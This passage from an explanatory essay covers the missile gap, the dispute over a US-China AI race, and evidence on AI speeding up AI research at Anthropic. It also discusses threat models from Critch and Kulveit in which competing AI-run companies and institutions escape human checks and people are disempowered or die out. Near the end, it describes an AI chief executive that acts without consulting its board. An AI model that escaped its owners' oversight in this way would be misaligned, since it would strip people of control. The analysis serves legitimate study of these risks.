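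The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at about 50. One of his reasons, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), was that such an aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. But Khrushchev was bluffing, and a country may also behave aggressively when it is bluffing.

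By then the United States had already responded. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led it to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. These continued after the gap had disappeared, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense throughout the build-up, said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. In the model above, both countries' arms would have drifted back down once A corrected its mistake. In reality, the armed services had plans, Congress had voted money and companies had contracts, and these no longer depended on the original belief.

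The Soviet force grew too. American agencies expected it to have 250–350 ICBM launchers by mid-1965, according to a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian, and it had about 1,600 by 1972. It is harder to say how much of this growth was a reaction to the American build-up. In their September 1961 estimate, American agencies had already judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable and had probably begun urgent work on a second generation of missiles in about 1958. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that after the missile gap, American forecasts had mostly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. He also argued that American spending on strategic forces had been falling while Soviet spending rose, which is hard to reconcile with a simple spiral.

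The missile gap is therefore good evidence that a false belief can produce a large build-up on one side, and weaker evidence that it can make the other side race. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA maintains that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames Soviet missile and space successes. The CIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a real event did start the alarm.

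### The dispute over a race with China

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of a real race to develop AI and the risks of describing AI development as a race. They feared that a race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They mentioned competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI, and did not claim that talk of a race was baseless.

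By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had taken a stronger position. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argued that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and through it to lasting dominance, was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He did not dispute that Chinese and American companies compete for customers, or that both countries' armed forces want AI.

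Several facts support him. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The strategy concentrates on using AI across the economy. China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions general AI, but only as something whose development paths the country will explore. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, though a state project to build AGI would probably need to. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

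Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that neither country's AI programme is as secret as the nuclear programmes were. They also doubt that the United States has consistently raced, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

Some evidence supports the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on the output of Anthropic's models. This evidence suggests that the companies are trying hard to catch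 up, but not that the state plans to reach AGI first.

The gap in spending is hard to interpret. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Chinese companies may spend less because US restrictions keep them from buying the advanced chips they want. Official plans are also imperfect evidence, because a government that wanted to race in secret would be unlikely to announce it. Much of the case that there is no race comes from a small group of people. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the same work.

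Early signs suggest that the story could become self-fulfilling. In the summer of 2025 the United States published an AI Action Plan that begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out, told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. American statements like this could weaken the case for caution in China, though one remark at a conference is too little evidence to tell how often they do.

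### The danger of denying a real race

Some analysts think the race is already real. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and criticizes the character of the people leading them. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. If so, telling one of them there is no race would only slow that side down.

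Governments have made this mistake. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Trusting the treaty was dangerous because it left them poorly prepared for an attack. But they needed good intelligence and vaccines, which new biological weapons of their own would not have provided.

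Racing can be reasonable even when the belief behind it proves wrong. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts that Germany decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb, so the United States was not in a race with it. American scientists could not have known this, and the article accepts that they were right to press for a bomb that year. It faults the lack of better intelligence, arguing that such intelligence might have changed the decision and left Soviet spies with no bomb design to steal.

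Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race for the sake of safety, because a healthy lead would let it give up some of that lead to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the American government would choose to slow down once ahead and the Chinese government would not attack while falling behind. A lead may also be hard to keep. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first one showed that the approach worked.

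Better information about the rival would help whichever view is right. In 1961 cameras could reveal missile sites, and today they can reveal large data centres. Chip orders and electricity use also give clues, but improvements in algorithms leave fewer traces. The Bulletin cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to pursue abilities that nobody has.

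### Stating a structural claim so that choices stay visible

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* objects that the usual talk about AI gives the technology "a sense of agency and momentum" that makes its present course look inevitable. One can acknowledge that competition is powerful without presenting that course as inevitable.

An executive can use the claim "The race forces companies to cut safety testing" as an excuse because it leaves out when this is true, how strong the pressure is and who could relieve it. A fuller version might start with the conditions under which a developer that tests alone will lose business, which are that no law requires every developer to test for a month before release and that customers can switch supplier within weeks. It would also include an estimate of the loss, since a company that loses 2 per cent of its customers can still test for the month,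 but one that loses half of them probably can't. Finally, it would include the people who could change the conditions. Legislators could require the tests, large customers could refuse to buy untested models, and the developers themselves could support such a law or fight it. An executive who accepts this version has to explain whether the company supported the law or fought it.

The same details would have made the missile gap easier to challenge. The claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead was true only if it was building missiles as fast as it could, and by 1960 spy planes had found little sign of that. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he would not reveal the secret flights that gave him reason to doubt it. Khrushchev could have stopped boasting about missiles he did not have.

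## How strong are the loops that speed up AI development?

Two reinforcing loops may be speeding up AI development. In the first, AI systems help researchers build better AI systems. In the second, better systems attract revenue and investment, which pay for the computing power to train the next ones. Most people accept that both loops exist, but they disagree about how strong each one is and how soon shortages of chips, electricity or easy improvements will slow them.

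The idea behind the first loop goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term differently. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even when humans still do almost all the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says AI has not reached that point.

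Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could also design better chips and, with robots, help manufacture them. Those loops would take longer to have an effect because new chips need factories. The measurements so far mostly concern software.

### A model of the research loop

Let A be software efficiency, so that when A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. A simple model of its growth is

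dA/dt = c · A¹⁻ᵇ · Rᵐ

Here R is research input, the combined work of people and AI systems, and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The exponent m measures how much faster research goes when R grows. If m is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, for instance because some duplicate one another's work.

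Suppose AI systems do the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more of them, so R grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵐ times as long as the one before. If m is larger than b, progress accelerates, and if m is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

This assumes that research needs only thinking, but researchers also need chips to train the models that test their ideas. If AI labour and computing power matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the labour raises R by only 41 per cent, which has the same effect as halving m. If nothing can substitute for chips, R eventually stops growing. The table shows these cases with invented values. In each case, b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

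| Case | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.6, enough chips | 0.93 | 3.7 |
| m = 0.35, enough chips | 1.11 | 8.3 |
| m = 0.6, fixed chips matter as much as labour | 1.15 | 10 |
| m = 0.6, more labour is useless without more chips | 1.41 | 37 |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. Modest changes in m, or in how well labour can make up for missing chips, therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Researchers aren't confident about either value. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

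### Is the gain above 1?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the loop's strength. Their test is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It would do so if the product of three quantities exceeded 1:

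- the return to research, or how much software efficiency eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent
- the response of research effort to more capable AI
- the response of AI capability to better software

This product is the loop's gain. In the simple model above, the return to research is m/b, and the other two factors multiply to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points when software efficiency doubles. Under these assumptions, the gain exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's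 research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. They compared this with a rise of 16 points since February 2025, which gives 9 per cent per point and implies a gain of about 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the benefit per point has been rising. The comparison is also loose because the survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are the difference between two other models.

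The threshold depends on uncertain figures. In one cited estimate, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows how the threshold would change, using an invented figure for faster growth in effort.

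| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 7-fold | 27% |

At 9 per cent per point, the loop would already sustain itself in the second row but would be far from doing so in the third. In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

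The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its gain at 0.1–0.2. The gain depends heavily on how productive AI makes researchers. Technical workers surveyed by METR said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those figures in the calculation above, instead of the fourfold estimate, lowers the gain to between 0.14 and 0.28. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

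### What the developers report

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps AI research comes from companies that sell AI. These are Anthropic's own figures up to mid-2026.

| Measure | Reported change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | From low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, not their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic calls this almost certainly an overstatement of productivity |
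| Staff estimates of their own output | 4 times as much with Mythos Preview (median of 130 people, March 2026) | Developers can overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | From about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code was |
| Proposing a better next research step than a person did | From 51% of cases in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Uses only cases in which the person had taken a detour |

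The last measure is the most relevant to whether AI could run research by itself. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 cases in which the person's next step was already good, the models suggested a better one only about 20 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions in both tests. Cunningham and colleagues list the 64 per cent figure among their best evidence for acceleration but don't mention how Anthropic chose the cases.

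In another experiment, agents built on Claude worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

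OpenAI's 100-fold figure is also self-reported, and it measures spending on AI help rather than the results of that help. A share can grow 100-fold only if it starts below 1 per cent, so most of the company's research computing may still have gone to other things.

Even large speedups on single tasks can have a small effect on the whole process. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish. The whole process becomes only 1.85 times as fast, and would be only twice as fast even if AI did its half instantly. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The same thing has happened at Anthropic, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

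### An outside measurement

The best independent evidence, published in November 2026, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

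METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

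According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the figure could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

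Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recent documentation for released models gave lower figures, first at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

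Anthropic itself had not declared a doubling. The threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. The two positions differ partly over the baseline. If progress was unusually slow in the years before October 2025, Anthropic could have doubled its pace since then and still be short of twice its best earlier rate.

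METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

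### Twice as fast is not yet self-sustaining

AI progress can double in speed even if the gain of the research loop is well below 1. Suppose the number of researchers and the supply of chips keep growing as before, and the gain rises from zero to 0.5. As in the example of companies cutting their safety testing, the loop multiplies the original change by 1/(1 − 0.5), so progress eventually becomes twice as fast and stays at that pace. The gain of 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would make it about 2.3 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but the figures are so rough that the agreement may be luck.

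If the gain were above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if the companies stopped hiring and buying chips. In the first year, this could look the same as a gain below 1. A second doubling of the pace, without faster growth in staff or chips, would be strong evidence that the gain had risen above 0.5.

The delay before a better model speeds up research also matters, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as separate from the gain. A company that takes six months to train, test and adopt each model will see the effects of a strong loop later than one that takes two months, and a pause after an incident lengthens the delay.

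METR's findings weaken Naam's September 2026 argument that there was no sign yet of faster progress, which was easier to defend when only released models were visible. His other arguments are that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that each increase in capability would speed up research by less, and that progress would require ever more money and chips. METR's report does not refute these, since Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant.

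The gain for the whole industry may also be larger than for any one company. For example, if two companies' research loops each have a gain of 0.7, neither company can sustain an acceleration alone. But if each company's improvements also help the other with a strength of 0.4, through published papers or departing staff, their combined gain is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. McCandlish gave a similar concern as a reason for the redactions, saying that an account of what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

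### From capability to revenue and back

The second loop runs through money, and its links rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Link | Evidence reported by Cunningham and colleagues | What the link rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → revenue | AI companies' revenue has grown about 3-fold a year, with outliers such as Anthropic | Current sales |
| Revenue → budgets | Outside investment pays for most of the companies' spending | Mainly expectations of future revenue |
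| Budgets → computing power | The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year | Supplies of chips and electricity |
| Computing power → capability | Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index | Past trends continuing |

The second link is the least secure. Investors buy shares or lend money because they expect later models to earn far more than today's. If they are right, the companies can buy computing power years before their customers could have paid for it. If they lose confidence, budgets shrink and progress slows, which gives investors another reason to hold back. Borrowing makes a reversal worse because a company must repay a loan even if the expected revenue never arrives.

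Evidence about the first loop can also affect the second. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR published its findings in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors who read that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research may pay more for the shares, and the company could use the money to buy chips. Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down.

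Doubling training compute raises the index by 4.5 points. Revenue would sustain the loop without help from investors if that rise were enough to double revenue, which works out to about 15 per cent more revenue per point. At recent rates of growth in computing power and software efficiency, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. If revenue triples in that time, it grows by 6 to 7 per cent per point. Dividing this by the required 15 per cent gives a loop gain of roughly 0.4. The real figure is probably lower, because revenue also grows when more customers learn to use existing models.

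Cunningham and colleagues left the revenue loop out of their calibration because they expect it to work more slowly, but their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds the gains of the loops together. The research loop contributes roughly 0.56 and the revenue loop roughly 0.42, for a total of 0.98, not counting the additional experiments and AI labour that revenue also pays for. Both figures are probably too high, so they are not evidence that AI development has passed the threshold. They do show that two loops can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

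A similar loop could run through the whole economy if AI raised output and the extra output paid for more chips. So far there is little sign of this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

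### Chips, electricity and the size of the economy

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Over a longer period, several balancing loops could become stronger.

One company can spend additional revenue on chips without much effect on their price, but when every AI company does so, chips become scarcer and each dollar buys less computing power until manufacturers expand production. The compute used to train notable models has grown 4–5-fold a year since 2010, faster than the recent growth in total chip capacity. The compute used in a single training run cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely, so its growth must eventually slow.

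Slower growth in compute would matter a great deal. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, growing compute accounts for 9–10 of the 17 points that the index gains each year, and better software for about 7. Some software improvements also work best in very large training runs, so a shortage of chips could slow software progress too. Developers might respond by looking for methods that make better use of small runs, which they have had little reason to do while compute was growing quickly.

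Data centres also need electricity, land and the consent of their neighbours. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This opposition is a balancing loop if each new project makes other towns more likely to object.

The size of the economy limits how far spending on AI computing can grow. If that spending started at 1 per cent of a country's output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of that output in a little over four years. Its growth would have to slow long before then unless AI also made the economy grow much faster.

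### Harder problems and lower prices

Research can get harder even when there are enough chips. METR tested this by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each additional 1 per cent of speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, but it fits the idea that AI quickly finds the easy improvements and then struggles to find more.

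AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, making one of them 100 times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by just under half. Further gains in the first step then help little until someone improves the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. They also think AI could become much better at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, without improving as quickly at other work.

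Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees that this will hold AI back. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, in which models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years, and that a sufficiently persistent researcher could find many improvements. The NanoGPT result is some evidence against his view, but later models may do better on the same task.

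Falling prices can weaken the revenue loop. Rivals often match a leading model within weeks or months, which gives customers a reason to demand lower prices and leaves the leader less time to recover its costs. Customers already seem to keep much of the benefit. In experiments, the value of AI chatbots to users, measured by how much money people would want in return for giving them up, was substantially greater than the companies' revenue.

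Cheaper AI also attracts more use, so price cuts can raise or lower revenue. If the price of a task halves and customers buy six times as many, revenue triples. If they buy only twice as many, revenue stays the same, and the money for a larger training run has to come from investors.

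## Would competition push people out of control even if each AI served its owner?

An AI system has one-to-one alignment if it does what its owner wants, whether the owner is a person, a company or a government. Critch argues that even if most systems came close to this, competition could take control away from people and eventually kill them. His critics reply that the owners of such systems would see the danger coming and stop it.

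### The Production Web

The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, March 2021) begins when several technology companies sell software that does the work of managers. The software reads a company's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions, and soon manages the staff directly. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another, until as a group they need no outside suppliers. Critch calls this group the production web. One member develops software that does engineering work, and within a few years machines replace nearly all the remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

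For a while, people enjoy very cheap goods, which makes it hard to convince a court that the companies are doing harm. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or only appease them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and people die out.

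This is version 1a. Critch then changes who does what.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs that AI takes over | Management | Engineering | Management |
| How companies handle money | They abandon slow banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep up |
| What governments do | They lose track of the companies | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, but some loosen their rules to attract business |
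| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

Version 1c changes the most, because governments respond and some people resist. Countries with loose rules boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone whose survival depends on them. Competition between countries therefore weakens the regulation that might have limited competition between companies.

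In all three versions, companies that automate less fall behind, and nobody agrees on a limit. The companies' aims are also the same in each version. Critch loosely describes these aims as maximising production, but says the real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training once tuned for good business practice. The stories don't explain why owners would put up with this.

### Institutions that no longer need people

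*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI system rebels. It argues that people keep institutions serving them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly by being needed. A company needs staff and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or an ideology needs people to repeat it. The paper argues that this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts but is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. It uses "gradual disempowerment" to mean what happens as AI removes this dependence step by step.

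In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Businesses cater to households because households have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, that income goes to whoever owns the AI, and businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. The process could start before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If students and employers expect a skill to become worthless, they stop investing in it, which makes people less able to compete when the AI arrives.

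In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks. Wages then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

Culture has depended on people in a different way. Communities that adopted very destructive beliefs tended to lose out to others, which limited how far such beliefs could spread. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most material, a harmful ideology can spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that AI helps to spread. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could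 then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small. The example shows that such patterns can pass between AI systems, but it doesn't show that this can happen without people, who did most of the spreading.

Governments need officials and soldiers as well as taxes. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government takes a risk when it mistreats the population it recruits them from. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce that risk, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.

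Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to correct one another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay an income to everyone who lost their job, people would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. AI companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising, which would bring them looser rules and still higher profits.

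Pensioners are a partial counterexample. In most rich democracies they do little paid work and depend on the state for much of their income, but they vote in large numbers and few governments dare to cut their pensions. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But younger workers pay for those pensions and expect to receive one themselves, so pensioners have allies on whom the state does depend. If AI replaced most workers, the state would no longer depend on those allies either.

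The argument also depends on how well institutions serve people now. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls them "fairly aligned", but *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if this estimate is wrong, everything based on it needs to be reconsidered. If governments and companies often ignore people they need, being needed protects people less than the theory assumes, so losing that protection would change less.

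### Why would companies stop paying their owners?

Critics replied to Critch in the discussion below his post in 2021, and much of what they said also applies to Kulveit and colleagues. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepted that competition forces companies to produce and reinvest as much as they can. A company whose AI chief executive served the shareholders would also automate fully, join the trade network and grow about as fast as any rival. But he argued that competition doesn't determine who ends up with the proceeds. The AI would hand over the profits when shareholders asked, and they could buy food, land and clean water. If those became scarce, the AI would have as much reason to secure them as to build another factory. And if the whole industry were heading for disaster, it could explain this to the board and ask for help.

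Christiano thinks the story is therefore about AI systems that fail to serve their owners, which alignment research already tries to prevent. He added that people have long competed in the same way, and that most of what they produce is still something people want.

Critch answered with a more detailed account of the boardroom. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to make sure it understands what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without consulting them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would fall behind its competitors, and competition law may prevent the boards from agreeing on a common rule. The companies end up serving people less well,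 even though each AI follows its instructions.

Christiano didn't accept that such a system was aligned. He argued that a system that takes its owner's property and returns it only when the owner checks every day is a central example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that the two men had different checks in mind. A check that took one team a couple of days would leave the owner in control of a system that had strayed only slightly. The original problem would be much more serious if the check took a large part of the effort that went into training the system.

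Critch also preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because tiny imperfections can add up. Suppose each major decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owner wanted. After 10,000 decisions with no correction, only 37 per cent remains. If the board restores the original aims after every 100 decisions, the figure never falls below 99 per cent. This example supports Critch's view only if the errors build on one another and the system doesn't detect them. An assistant that really aimed to help would ask when unsure, without waiting for a scheduled review. The danger therefore depends largely on how far AI systems drift when nobody checks them, which companies could measure.

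### How quickly do cautious owners fall behind?

Critch's more general worry was that organisations that only want more resources would outgrow those that also care about other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He imagined an economy in which owners save and reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one owner saves only 95 per cent and spends the rest.

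If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the holder's share of the economy changes by a factor of

G^(s/S − 1)

Here G is how many times larger the economy becomes, s is the holder's saving rate and S is the average rate. Christiano wrote that the holder's share would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. By the formula, the holder would keep 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 per cent, of the original share. Halving the share would take growth of about 28 million-fold. The correction helps Christiano's argument, since the holder falls behind even more slowly than he thought. The holder also becomes almost 6,900 times richer while spending 5 per cent of income, compared with 1 per cent for the average owner.

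At 3 per cent growth a year, a 10,000-fold expansion takes about 310 years. At 30 per cent, which some people expect from advanced AI, it takes 35. The share is the same in both cases because it depends only on how much the economy has grown.

The example assumes that the holder earns the same return on investments as everyone else. The table shows what happens if the return is lower, for instance because the holder's companies wait for people to approve decisions.

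| Holder's saving rate | Holder's return compared with the average | Part of the original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Same | 69% |
| 80% | Same | 17% |
| 50% | Same | 1% |
| 95% | 10% lower | 28% |
| 95% | 20% lower | 12% |
| 95% | 50% lower | 0.8% |

Owners can thus afford to spend a little on what they value, but they lose most of their position if they run their businesses with even a modest handicap. Critch's boards dropped their meetings to avoid such a handicap. The savings example is a reply to the fear that generosity loses to greed, but it is a reply to the fear about slow checks only if AI systems serve their owners well without those checks.

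Taxes could reduce or remove the disadvantage. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, the wealth of the holder who saves 95 per cent grows by 9.6 per cent, so a yearly transfer to them worth 0.4 per cent of that wealth would keep their share constant. Christiano noted that taxes usually move much more than this from high savers to low savers. Low-tax countries might attract more investment and outgrow the others, but he expected this to happen even more slowly.

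The calculation also assumes that people keep what they own. If a government or an invading army seized a third of the holder's wealth once, the holder would lose more than they would by saving less throughout 10,000-fold growth. Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm through insecure property or a war between countries that save at different rates. Someone who owns nothing and lives on wages starts with no share, so the example gives most workers no reassurance unless a government provides them with one.

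Property owners can lose influence even if nobody seizes their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. In the table's terms, the landowners' assets grew more slowly than factories did. People who own ordinary houses and pension funds when AI arrives could be in a similar position, unless those funds also buy the fastest-growing companies.

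### Could governments or AI negotiators stop it?

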